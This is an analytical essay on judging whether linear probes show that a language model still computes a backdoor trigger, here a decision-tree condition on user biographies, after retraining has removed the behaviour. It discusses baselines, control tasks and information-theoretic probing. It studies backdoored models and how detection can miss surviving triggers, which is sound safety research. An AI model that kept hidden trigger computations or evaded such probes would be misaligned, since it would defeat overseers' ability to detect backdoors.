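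A probe accuracy of 90% could mean that the model has completely lost one condition of the tree, or that it still computes the full rule. Suppose a probe had access to every part of the tree except marriage, and treated all unemployed men as untriggered. It would miss only the married ones, which at the tree's frequencies would give it about 90% accuracy on balanced data. A probe reading a slightly noisy version of the whole tree could get the same score.

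Järviniemi's main reservation about generalising was that he had deliberately trained the model to follow a conditional policy, whereas he was more worried about models that pick up unwanted conditional behaviour on their own. The model was also fairly small, and full fine-tuning might give different results from LoRA.

One reader suggested repeating the experiment with more targeted unlearning methods, such as RMU, which developers use to remove hazardous knowledge. Järviniemi guessed that probe accuracy would then be low, as the paper introducing RMU had found in its own setting. However, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* reports that the method mostly works by flooding the residual stream with "junk" when the context is hazardous, and that a simple intervention to clear the junk mostly restores the model's coherence. So even if probe accuracy were low, the junk might be hiding the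 trigger from the probe without removing it.

In the same reply, Järviniemi described a smaller test without retraining. He asked a model for the median of seven numbers, and in a second version added that the answer would help with a harmful plan, which made the model refuse. Probes for the correct answer were about equally accurate in both cases. This suggests that the model still computed the median when it refused to give it, although a probe could estimate the median fairly well from the general size of the numbers alone.

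### The premises

When someone argues from high accuracy on a complicated trigger to computation by the model, they rely on three premises:

1. No cheap shortcut predicts the label.
2. The probe cannot build the rule itself.
3. The model has no other reason to represent the rule.

If all three are true, high probe accuracy is evidence that the model computes the trigger because of its backdoor training, but the trigger being complicated doesn't imply any of them.

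Probes can rely on shortcuts that are hard to spot. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) used probes to test whether a language model choosing a path in small symbolic worlds also represented the available paths it did not choose. An exploratory analysis showed that a probe could use information about the chosen path to identify the unchosen one by elimination. Sion then built pairs of worlds in which the chosen path and the representations of the candidates stayed the same while the correct answer changed. Probe accuracy on these pairs was 52.1%, not clearly above chance.

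The most obvious shortcut for a probe of a compound trigger is to read the separate conditions, because transformers carry forward a lot of incidental detail. Shalev Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, compared arithmetic prompts that differed in a single token. Every varied token left a trace at the last position of the prompt, including numbers in irrelevant sentences and the name of a colour. A probe that seems to read a computed value may therefore be reading the inputs. For the tree, the additive baseline tests for this by working out how much accuracy the separate conditions can provide.

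The premise about the probe looks safe at first, since a linear probe cannot multiply conditions together. But the tree has a structure that makes the probe's job easier. Write $m$ for male, $e$ for employed, $d$ for a doctorate, $r$ for married, $p$ for a premium account, $s$ for a secure connection and $a$ for any age except 45, each equal to 1 if true and 0 if false. The trigger is then

$$z = m\,e\,d + m(1-e)\,r + (1-m)\,p\,s + (1-m)(1-p)\,a$$

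No user can belong to two of the four groups, so at most one term equals 1 and the sum is exactly the trigger. A model might represent employed men with doctorates, married unemployed men and the other two kinds of user separately, without representing what they have in common. A linear probe could add the four signals and be 100% accurate. As in the case where the model supplies nine layers and the probe supplies one, the model would do most of the computation, but the value for the whole tree would exist only in the probe.

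*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) interprets its results similarly. Simple probes recovered the correct answer to arithmetic questions with over 90% accuracy even when the model answered wrongly. But the paper considers it more plausible that the probes refined partial, noisy information than that they read a clean representation of the answer.

A probe can also learn a rule as a lookup table. Shalev Merin found a case of this in Qwen2.5-7B's activations just before the model wrote the sum or difference of two digits. A linear probe could read four random functions of the digits with 99–100% accuracy, about as well as it could read the sum or the difference. The activations evidently kept each pair of digits distinct, so the probe could learn the right answer for each pair. The tree's seven conditions have only 128 combinations, so 1,000 training examples would include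 each combination about eight times on average. That could be enough if the activations keep the combinations apart. Barez and colleagues add that a sufficiently expressive probe can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise. Control tasks give the probe arbitrary labels to learn, to test how much of its score it can produce by itself.

The remaining premise is that only the backdoor training would lead the model to represent the rule. Few people would expect ordinary text to teach a model the whole tree, but the probe can add up separate pieces, so a few incidental representations, such as one of employed men with doctorates, could raise the score. Comparison models test for this, because a probe should also be able to decode from them any combination that a model represents without training on the trigger.

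Even if all the premises are true, the model may not *use* the trigger. Testing whether it does requires intervening on the activations, and this test matters most after the behaviour has disappeared.

### Reading accuracy as a likelihood ratio

The premises are rarely simply true or false. A shortcut may explain some of the accuracy, and a probe may do a small part of the work. It is therefore better to ask how much more likely the accuracy is if the model computes the trigger than if it doesn't. Let $A$ be the result that the probe reaches at least 90% accuracy, and let $C$ be the claim that the model computes the trigger. Bayes' rule gives

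$$\frac{P(C \mid A)}{P(\text{not } C \mid A)} = \frac{P(A \mid C)}{P(A \mid \text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. The second is the tester's odds on $C$ before seeing the result. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however high the accuracy is.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a probe would reach 90% accuracy in 80% of the cases where a model computes the trigger. The table shows how the conclusion changes with the chance of reaching 90% when the model does not compute the trigger. It covers a tester who initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model computes it, and a more sceptical tester who puts that chance at 10%.

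| Chance of 90% accuracy without computation | Likelihood ratio | Probability of computation, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 40 | 98% | 82% |
| 20% | 4 | 80% | 31% |
| 60% | 1.3 | 57% | 13% |
| 80% | 1 | 50% | 10% |

The probe meets the same 90% threshold in every row, but the rows differ in how easily something else could have produced the score. Each of the three premises is a reason to think another explanation is unlikely. If one premise fails badly enough, the other two don't help. For example, a probe that can build the rule on its own will score well even if there are no shortcuts and the model has no other reason to represent the trigger.

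It also matters how likely a probe is to score high when the model does compute the trigger, especially if the probe fails. Shalev Merin showed that a digit copied from the question was present at the last token of the prompt in four models. Ordinary probes, which use one prompt at a time, identified it with at most 52% accuracy even after training on about 45,000 questions (chance was 10%). If probes often miss information that is there, a low score is weak evidence about whether the model computes the trigger. This is less of a worry for Järviniemi's prompts, which always present the biography in the same format. Shalev Merin's ordinary probes identified digits almost perfectly when the prompts differed only in their numbers.

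The backdoored model's reliable answers already showed that it was computing the rule, so the probe's 100% score adds little evidence of that. The score is more useful for locating where the model combines the conditions, because it shows that a linear probe could decode the rule by layer 13, before the model had written any of its explanation. It also shows that this kind of probe can succeed when the computation is certainly taking place.

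After the removal, the probe result is the only evidence of what the model still computes, and its accuracy is 85–90%. Accuracy should have stayed near 100% if the model had gone on computing the trigger exactly as before, and fallen back to about 74% if the new training had undone the old. The observed accuracy is much more likely if some of the backdoor's machinery survived, but that could mean anything from a slightly degraded computation of the whole tree to a few leftover pieces.

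### What the 74% baseline excludes

Järviniemi designed the comparison with the original model to check that his trigger was complicated enough, but it also gives some support to all three premises. The original model received the same kind of prompts, and he used the same kind of probe with the same amount of training data. If an accidental regularity in the biographies had revealed the label, the probe could have used it on the original model too. The backdoor training clearly changed something, and the result also counts against the idea that a linear probe could learn the tree from any Llama activations, or that ordinary training had already made the whole tree linearly readable at that token.

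But the baseline doesn't show that training taught the model to compute the trigger. A user's marital status or connection type had no particular use at the start of the original model's answer, but such details mattered in the 100,000 training examples. Training may therefore have made the separate conditions easier to read at that token, which alone could explain at least part of the rise above 74%. It can't explain the 100% score, because no weighted sum of the conditions reproduces the tree. It could explain some of the advantage that remains after the removal, and how much depends on the best score a weighted sum can reach.

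The training may also have made the model mix the biographical details more thoroughly, so that a probe could read many different rules from them. Comparing the backdoored model with the original cannot distinguish this general mixing from a representation of one particular tree. A model trained on a *different* tree over the same fields would be a better comparison, because its training would also reward attending to the biographies.

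Järviniemi also thought the original model probably already did some computation with age, gender and the other attributes, in different amounts for each, which made the baseline messy. In retrospect, he would have used made-up attributes, such as random ID numbers or meaningless yes-or-no properties.

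## Calculating what a shortcut could score

A tester can calculate what many shortcuts would score before training a probe, using only the trigger's rule and how often each condition holds. The simplest shortcut always guesses the more common label, and its accuracy is the majority baseline. A slightly better one uses only one condition. For complex triggers, the most important shortcut weights every condition separately and compares the total with a threshold. The additive baseline is the best accuracy that any choice of weights can reach.

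### Why separate conditions amount to a weighted sum

If a model carries the conditions separately, their signals simply add up, as in the sum for the sleeper agents' year and topic. With $k$ conditions, let $x_i$ be 1 if condition $i$ holds and 0 otherwise, and let $v_i$ be the vector that condition $i$ adds to the residual stream. Then

$$h_\ell(x) = c + \sum_{i=1}^{k} x_i v_i \quad\Rightarrow\quad w^\top h_\ell(x) + b = (w^\top c + b) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} (w^\top v_i)\, x_i$$

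where $c$ is whatever all the prompts have in common. The probe's score is a weighted sum of the conditions, with $w^\top v_i$ as the weights. On such a model, a linear probe can beat the additive baseline only by luck in the choice of test prompts. Real activations also vary for reasons unrelated to the conditions, but this noise only makes the probe worse.

If a probe clearly beats the additive baseline, the activations must contain a signal that depends on several conditions jointly. Models that never saw the trigger can contain such a signal too, so it may not come from backdoor training.

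### Three small triggers

If two conditions, A and B, are independent and each holds half the time, each row of their truth table covers a quarter of the inputs.

| A | B | A and B | A exclusive-or B |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For "A and B", the majority baseline is 75%, because the trigger fires in only one of the four rows. The rule A + B ≥ 2 is right in every row, so the additive baseline is 100%. It stays at 100% however many conditions are added, so even a perfect probe score on a long conjunction is no evidence that the model combined the conditions.

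Exclusive-or is a much better test. The majority baseline is 50%, and using either condition alone to predict the trigger also gives 50%. The rule A + B ≥ 1 is wrong only when both conditions hold, so it scores 75%. No weighted sum can get all four rows right, so 75% is the additive baseline. If the trigger fires when an odd number of conditions hold, the additive baseline is still 75% for three conditions and falls to 69% for four.

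Decision trees consist of rules of the form "if A then B, else C". If the three conditions are independent and each is true half the time, each row below covers an eighth of the inputs.

| A | B | C | Trigger | 2C + A + B | Total at least 2? |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no |
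| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | **yes (wrong)** |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | yes |

The majority baseline is 50%. Reading B alone gives 75%, because B decides the answer when A holds and is right half the time otherwise. The weighted sum in the table makes one mistake in eight, so it scores 87.5%. No other weights can do better, because whatever the weights, the triggering rows (1,1,0) and (0,0,1) have the same combined total as the non-triggering rows (1,0,1) and (0,1,0), so at least one of the four is misclassified.

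A probe could score 87% on this trigger from the separate conditions alone, so that score is not strong evidence of a branching computation.

The additive baseline is a ceiling, and an ordinary probe may fall well short of it because logistic regression minimises its loss rather than maximising accuracy. If you fit it to the bare conditions of the exclusive-or trigger, the best weights are all zero and it performs at chance, 25 points below the additive baseline. On the if-then-else trigger it gives B and C equal weight and A none, which yields about 75%. Both the ceiling and the score of the probe's own type of classifier, given only the conditions, are worth calculating. A probe that scores between them does better than its type of classifier normally would with the separate conditions, but an additive combination of those conditions could still reach the same accuracy.

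### The decision tree's baselines

The frequencies in *An experiment on hidden cognition* are enough to calculate the same baselines for the "surprise" trigger. On the balanced data, they are:

| Shortcut | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Majority | 50% |
| Gender alone | 64.8% |
| Seven conditions, least-squares weights | about 75% |
| Seven conditions, weights chosen for accuracy | at least 82.9% |
| Upper limit for any weighted sum | just under 90% |

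Gender is the best single condition. Two-thirds of the users who satisfy the tree are not male, and 63% of those who don't satisfy it are male, so guessing "triggered" for everyone who isn't male is right 64.8% of the time.

Least squares, a standard way of fitting weights, gives the same weight to each of the four facts that settle a branch (a doctorate, marriage, a secure connection, an age other than 45). It subtracts slightly more for being male and gives little weight to employment or the premium account. The 82.9% comes from a stranger rule. In the notation used for the tree earlier, it predicts the trigger when

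$$5d + 2s + (1-p) + a + 0.45\,r + 0.45\,(1-e) - 2.8\,m \;\ge\; 2$$

This rule flags 88.1% of the users who satisfy the tree and clears 77.8% of those who don't. A doctorate outweighs everything else, so it flags every user who has one.

The upper limit comes from counting conflicts like the one in the if-then-else table. One occurs among the men, one among the other users, and more between the two groups. For example, suppose a man and a woman both satisfy the tree, but his account details and age would not qualify a woman, and her job, education and marital status would not qualify a man. If only their genders are swapped, neither satisfies the tree, but their combined total stays the same for any set of weights. Each conflict therefore forces at least one mistake. Counting as many of these three kinds of conflict as fit in the population without overlap gives a limit of just under 90% for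 any weighted sum. A computer could find the exact additive baseline, since the seven conditions allow only 128 kinds of user.

Järviniemi's probe scored 74% on the original model, which is about what an ordinary fit to the seven separate conditions would give. We therefore don't need to assume that the original model combined any of them.

The 85% that remained after 10,000 normal-only examples is harder to interpret. It is only about two points above the 82.9% rule, and the sampling error on the average of two runs is about one point, so a model that still represented each condition clearly but no longer combined them could in principle account for nearly all of it. But a probe would need very unusual weights to score that high, and fitting it in the normal way would more likely give about 75%. The result suggests, but does not establish, that the model still combined the conditions to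 some extent. The same is true of the roughly 90% measured soon after the behaviour disappeared, which is at the upper limit.

### Rare branches

A trigger can have many branches even if most inputs follow only a few of them. In "if A then B, else C", suppose A holds with probability $\alpha \ge \tfrac12$, while B and C are still each true half the time. Reading B alone scores $(1+\alpha)/2$, and the best weighted sum scores $(3+\alpha)/4$.

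| How often A holds | B alone | Best weighted sum |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 75% | 87.5% |
| 80% | 90% | 95% |
| 95% | 97.5% | 98.75% |

At 95%, a probe that ignores the branching completely gets 97.5%, so the extra branch costs it almost nothing.

Järviniemi avoided this kind of mistake with the condition "any age except 45" by making 45 common enough that the condition held only 67% of the time. If the ages had been spread evenly from 18 to 80, it would have held for more than 98% of users. Ignoring age would then have reduced the rule for users who aren't male to "no premium account or a secure connection", and a weighted sum can reproduce an "or" exactly. This simpler rule would have misclassified fewer than 1% of those users. On Järviniemi's data, it would misclassify one in six of them.

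The remedy is to choose the frequencies so that inputs reach each branch equally often and the trigger fires half the time within each branch. Järviniemi balanced only the overall number of triggered and untriggered inputs, so gender still helped predict the trigger. If a doctorate, marriage, a secure connection and an age other than 45 each held half the time, guessing from gender alone would be 50% accurate, and guessing from any single condition would be at most 62.5% accurate.

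Reporting accuracy for each branch also helps, even when the frequencies are already fixed. In the if-then-else example, a weighted sum must get at least one of the four conflicting cases wrong, and each case makes up a quarter of its branch. Its accuracy on the worse branch therefore cannot exceed 75%, however rare that branch is. The 82.9% rule shows how much an overall figure can hide. Its accuracy at the tree's original frequencies is:

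| Group | The 82.9% rule | Always guessing the group's majority label |
|---|---:|---:|
| Employed men | 100% | 75% |
| Men who are not employed | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| Not male, premium account | 87.5% | 50% |
| Not male, no premium account | 79.2% | 66.7% |

For unemployed men, the rule is worse than guessing "not triggered" every time. A probe with the same overall score but good accuracy in all four groups would be much better evidence.

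### Near misses

When a trigger has many conditions, random sampling produces very few near-misses, which are inputs that fail exactly one condition. For example, a trigger might require ten independent conditions, each true half the time. On a dataset split evenly between triggered inputs and random untriggered ones, a probe that can read only three of the conditions will still score about 94%, because a random untriggered input meets all three only about one time in eight. If the untriggered inputs are all near-misses instead, the same probe scores 65%.

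Near misses force the probe to read every condition of a conjunction, but they can't show that the model combined them. Branching rules allow a sharper test. Changing only the employment of an unemployed single man with a doctorate switches the trigger on, while the same change to a married man without a doctorate switches it off. A weighted sum gives employment one fixed weight, so its score has to move in the same direction both times. If the probe's score consistently rises for the first man and falls for the second, the activations contain more than the separate conditions. The tester can conclude this without knowing the additive baseline.

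Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, show what can happen when the training data contains no near misses. They trained probes on activations to tell harmful prompts from ordinary ones, and the probes scored above 98% on held-out prompts from the same datasets. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content while keeping the grammar and length, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Accuracy fell by 60 to 90 percentage points because the probes kept flagging the harmless versions. When GPT-4o also rephrased those versions, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%.

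Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned phrasing and vocabulary more than harmfulness. That seems right about these probes, but the activations could still contain information about harm, since nothing in the training data required a probe to use it.

### Classifiers that see only the text

The additive baseline covers only shortcuts that use the conditions the designer wrote down. Triggered prompts may also be longer, or a language model that wrote them may have favoured certain words. To check for shortcuts like these, the tester trains a classifier on the text alone, using the same labels and train-test split as the probe.

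The usual choice is a bag of words, which records how often each word occurs and discards the order. TF-IDF is a version that gives less weight to words found in most prompts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares probes for unsafe prompts with logistic regression on single words, on single words plus adjacent pairs, and on sequences of three to five characters, and with prompt length alone. The character sequences did best, so the paper used them as its baseline.

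If a bag-of-words classifier scores as well as the probe, the label can be predicted from vocabulary, and the probe's score is weak evidence about the model. A linear classifier on single words computes a weighted sum of those words, so it can't reproduce a branching rule, just as a weighted sum of the conditions can't.

Longer word sequences can at least partly capture combinations of conditions. In the example prompt from Järviniemi's data, the marriage line directly follows the employment line, and the connection line directly follows the premium account line. The three-word sequence "unemployed married yes" therefore combines two conditions, as does "yes connection secure". Apart from gender, these are two of the tree's four ways to trigger. A text classifier that uses three-word sequences therefore has each of these combinations as a single feature. Shuffling the order of the lines from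 prompt to prompt would prevent this.

The model's own input embeddings, the vectors it assigns to tokens before the first layer, provide a similar baseline. Averaged over the prompt, they amount to a compressed bag of words in the model's vocabulary, so if a probe on a later layer beats them, that layer has made some information easier to read than it was in the tokens alone. Averaging matters because the final token is often the same formatting token in every prompt, and a classifier trained only on its input embedding will then be at chance whatever the trigger. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) tested probes on ten emotions, where chance was 10%. The input embeddings gave 54.5% accuracy, TF-IDF gave 54.6%, and the best probe, at layer 11, reached 63.6%. Words alone therefore accounted for most of the probe's accuracy above chance, and the layers in between added about nine points.

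Sentence embeddings are a tougher comparison. They come from a separate network trained to summarise a text's meaning in one vector, and that network can combine facts just as a language model can. If a classifier trained on these embeddings matches the probe's accuracy, the label may still depend on meaning, but the backdoored model's ability to represent it is not special.

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, compared probes with both word-based classifiers and sentence embeddings. Each request had three yes-or-no labels for what it requires of an AI system: outside information, calculation or reasoning, and a change to something in the world. The labels combine into eight classes. For most of the data, they wrote a matched request for each class in every scenario, so a probe couldn't infer the class from the topic. Probes on four models got all three labels right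 for 92.5% to 94.8% of the test requests.

Choo and colleagues also built 220 requests with misleading wording. One asks how many cables a report titled "Current Stock" lists, which seems to require live inventory data, but the number is in the request. On these requests, the probes beat the strongest text baseline by 20 to 24 percentage points. This is good evidence that the probes were using more than vocabulary, but it isn't evidence of combination, because they trained a separate probe for each of the three labels and counted a request as correct when all three were right. To test for combination, they would have needed a single linear probe for a label such as "exactly one of the first two".

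In many other comparisons, the gap is small or runs the other way:

- Wang and colleagues got 84% to 100% accuracy on harmful prompts from a classifier that only counts words and short word sequences. Most of its scores were above 95%, close to the probes' results on the same data.
- *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.97 for TF-IDF on the text of the responses. The activation probes were better by 0.03 to 0.08 on Llama and by only 0.01 to 0.03 on Gemma.
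- In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), TF-IDF detected jailbreak attempts with an AUROC of 0.981, compared with 0.932 and 0.669 for activation-based detectors on two models. For toxicity, the activations were slightly ahead (0.952 and 0.926 against 0.903), and for sentiment they led by 13 points. The activation-based detectors had no labels for the model they were tested on, which favours TF-IDF.

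A text classifier that does well on data similar to its training data may still do poorly on data from other sources. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a TF-IDF classifier trained on synthetic conversations did significantly worse than a probe on the separate evaluation datasets. It is therefore useful to also test both the classifier and the probe on prompts from a new source, especially if they score about the same on the original data.

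Comparing a probe with a text baseline can also help show when a model works something out. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studied models that decide whether to intervene, reports that probes beat TF-IDF on the prompt only modestly before the model had reasoned about the decision, but substantially afterwards. Without the baseline, a high probe score before the reasoning could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the model had already decided, even though the prompt's wording also helped predict the decision.

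A simple way to report these results is to subtract the strongest baseline's accuracy from the probe's best accuracy and count only the difference as evidence of information inside the model, as *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) does. For a complex trigger, the baselines should include the additive one. To keep the comparison fair, the tester can choose the probe's layer using only the training data, as *Why2Speak* does, and use the test set only for the final score.

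A text baseline can also be too strong, so the text classifier should be about as simple as the probe. A program that learns decision trees could score 100% on the biographies, but that wouldn't undermine the probe's result, because the probe tests whether the model has done work that a linear probe cannot do.

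## Checking that the probe did not learn the trigger itself

A linear probe takes thousands of numbers as input, and a weighted sum of that many numbers can reproduce rules that the model never represented. The probe could therefore reproduce the decision tree, even though no weighted sum of the seven conditions can. The Stanford NLP Group's *Designing and Interpreting Probes* compares the problem to a camera. A neural network can learn to recognise objects from a camera's pictures, but that doesn't mean the camera has learned to recognise them.

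### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how often a linear boundary can separate points that have arbitrary labels. Suppose there are $n$ points in $d$ dimensions and each point has one of two labels, which allows $2^n$ labellings. If the points are in general position, meaning that any $d$ or fewer of them are linearly independent, the number of labellings that a linear boundary can separate is

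$$C(n, d) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{i}$$

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. For some separable labellings of the first $n$ points, a separating boundary can pass exactly through the new point. A tiny shift then puts the new point on either side, so each of these labellings produces two. Every other labelling produces only one. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so there are $C(n, d-1)$ labellings of the first kind, and

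$$C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d-1)$$

The formula applies to boundaries through the origin, like those of Järviniemi's probes, which had no constant term. For a probe with a constant term, the formula applies with one more dimension.

With a constant term, the four combinations of two conditions are therefore four points in three dimensions. The formula gives 14 separable labellings out of 16, all except exclusive-or and its opposite. If the model also represents "both conditions hold", that adds a fourth dimension and makes all 16 labellings separable. The probe can then get exclusive-or by adding the two conditions and subtracting "both" twice. In that case, the probe itself computes exclusive-or, using a different combination of the conditions that the model computed.

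The residual stream of Llama-3-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so a linear probe can fit any labelling of up to 4,096 prompts in general position. It can fit about 98% of labellings of 8,000 prompts, half of those of 8,192, and about 1% of those of 8,400. Järviniemi used only 1,000 training prompts, so a probe could probably have fitted them perfectly even if he had labelled them at random, and only held-out accuracy can be evidence here.

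Real activations may not be in general position. *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) points out that if they all lie in a smaller subspace, Cover's formula applies with the dimension of that subspace. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) extends the theory to data with more complicated low-dimensional structure and proves that the dimension the points span gives an upper limit even when they are not in general position.

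This limit matters for the decision tree and its 128 kinds of user. If the activations carried the conditions only as separate signals, the 128 kinds would span at most eight dimensions, including one for what all the prompts have in common. A linear probe could then fit at most 190 billion of the $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible labellings, and the tree's labelling is not one of them. If the model mixed the conditions so thoroughly that the 128 kinds spanned 128 dimensions, a probe could fit every labelling, so it could learn any rule about these users, including the tree.

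### What held-out accuracy can hide

Cover also showed that, for random separable labellings in many dimensions, the labelled points almost never determine the label of a new point until there are more than two points per dimension. At four points per dimension, or 16,384 prompts for Llama, a probe could still give about a third of new points either label while fitting all the existing labels.

Probes often do much better than this on held-out prompts, because real labels aren't random and fitting favours some boundaries over others. High held-out accuracy therefore shows that the activations contain some regularity the probe can use, but that regularity may only be a recognisable signal for each kind of user.

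With a random split of Järviniemi's prompts, about 99% of test prompts describe a kind of user that is also in the training set. A lookup table with one label for each kind would therefore score over 99%, even with random guesses on the rest.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring a probe's ability to memorise. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, for parts of speech, using 45 tags. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept in every sentence. For example, "ran" might always get tag 10 and "dog" tag 15.

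The control task's tags are random, so the model can't have learned them in advance. But each word always has the same tag, so a probe can learn the tags by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Its maximum accuracy is the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus whatever it gets right by guessing on the rest. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

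| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large nonlinear one is much better at learning arbitrary answers. Even the linear probe got 71.2% of the random tags right, so linearity alone doesn't prevent memorisation. Dropout, a common way to constrain a network by randomly switching off units during training, did not consistently reduce memorisation. Limiting the hidden layer to ten units reduced it a lot and barely lowered accuracy on the real task.

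The nonlinear probe also often tagged singular proper nouns as plural, such as "Operations" in the name of a company. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it detected the final "s" and the proper noun separately and combined them. If so, a probe for a compound trigger might combine the trigger's parts in the same way.

Layers can rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, so a probe there can rely on it more. They offer this as an alternative explanation for the first layer's higher accuracy, not as proof that the second layer represents parts of speech better. Similarly, the layer where a trigger probe is most accurate may just be the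 one where the biographical details are easiest to tell apart.

### The objection from information theory

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, think it is a mistake to prefer weak probes. In their view, the natural aim of probing is to estimate the mutual information between the label and the activations, which is how much knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the label. In the notation used here, a probe's average loss on new data is

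$$\text{loss} = H(z) - I(z; h) + \text{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

where $H(z)$ is the initial uncertainty about the label, $I(z;h)$ is the mutual information, and the last term measures how far the probe's probabilities $q$ are from the best possible predictions $p$ given the activations. That term is never negative, so $H(z)$ minus the loss can only underestimate the information. The best probe gives the closest estimate, however complex it is. Pimentel and colleagues therefore call it a false dichotomy to ask whether the representation encodes the property or the probe has learned the task.

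They also criticise control tasks directly. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table with no learned parameters, so choosing probes for high selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, since knowing a language involves much of it. They argue that the nonlinear probe, despite its mistakes with plural names, was more accurate overall and so less likely to mislead.

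Their alternative is a control function, which keeps the real labels but removes information from the representation. They replaced the vectors of the language model BERT with vectors that depend only on the word, and measured how much information this lost. BERT provided at most 12% more information about grammatical relations between words than fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context. It did better than fastText on parts of speech in only five of eleven languages.

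In a reply, *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) defends the dichotomy, arguing that a low loss can have two different causes, a large $I(z;h)$ or a small KL term. The paper also argues that control tasks and control functions have nearly identical errors, so it shouldn't matter much which one a researcher uses. The experimental support for this is weak. Over 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlations between the two criteria were only 0.09 to 0.16, although the paper notes that accuracy and loss agreed no better with each other.

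Information is the wrong quantity to measure for a trigger, although Pimentel and colleagues are right about information itself. If an exclusive-or trigger fires half the time and the activations reveal both conditions, they contain the full one bit of information about the trigger even if the model has not combined the conditions. A perfect probe would find that bit whether or not the model has combined them. A restricted probe can sometimes distinguish the two cases, because the rule is easier to extract when the model has already combined the conditions. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge ease of extraction as another reading of such experiments and recommend that future work define it more rigorously.

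### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure in bits how easily labels can be extracted from activations. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send him the labels in as short a message as possible. If the activations make the labels easy to predict, she needs few bits.

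In the simpler of their two methods, the online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks. The first $t_1$ labels cost one bit each if there are two classes. Both of them then train the same probe on what Bob has received, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain after every block. The total cost is

$$L = t_1 - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_i(z_j \mid h_j)$$

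where $p_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels and $t_S$ is the total number of labels. A probe that learns quickly makes the message short.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two triggers each have 1,000 labelled prompts. A probe for the first trigger is at chance until it has seen 100 prompts, then gives the right label a probability of 95% every time. A probe for the second reaches the same level only after 500 prompts. Their final accuracy is the same, but encoding the labels takes about 167 bits for the first trigger and about 537 for the second.

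Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a large nonlinear probe. On ELMo's first layer, accuracy was 97.5% on parts of speech and 91.9% on the control task, which uses random tags. The other method, which counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights as well as its errors, gave 85,000 bits for the real tags and 470,000 for the random ones. The online code gave similar figures. On the word vectors below the first layer, the probe was more accurate on the control task (96.3% against 93.7%), but the real tags still took fewer bits. The results were stable across ten probe designs, so there was no need to search for a selective one.

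However, description length does not support the reversal between ELMo's layers. The real tags took 103,000 bits to encode using the second layer, more than using the first, so parts of speech still seem easier to extract from the first. Random tags were also harder to learn from the second layer, which fits Hewitt and Liang's explanation that word identity is less accessible there.

The online code depends on the order of the examples, so a single run on a small dataset can be misleading. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) averages its results over ten random reshuffles.

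### Random trees as control tasks

Hewitt and Liang's control task gives each word a random label. The direct equivalent for a trigger gives a random label to each of the 128 kinds of user. This measures how well the probe can memorise, but it is too easy for the decision tree to beat. Each branch of the tree involves only three conditions, whereas a random table usually depends on all seven in complicated ways. A model that combined pairs and triples of facts for unrelated reasons would make the tree easier to read than a random table, even if it did not treat this particular tree specially.

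A fairer control is a random tree of the same shape. The real tree has one condition at the top, two on the next level and four at the bottom. Shuffling the seven conditions among these places and choosing whether each bottom condition counts when true or when false gives $7! \times 2^4 = 80{,}640$ different trees. A tester can draw several hundred of them and, for each one, relabel the prompts and train a new probe. The model only has to process the prompts once because the activations stay the same.

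The procedure should otherwise match the one for the real trigger. If the tester chose the best of 32 layers for the real tree, they should also choose the best layer for each random tree.

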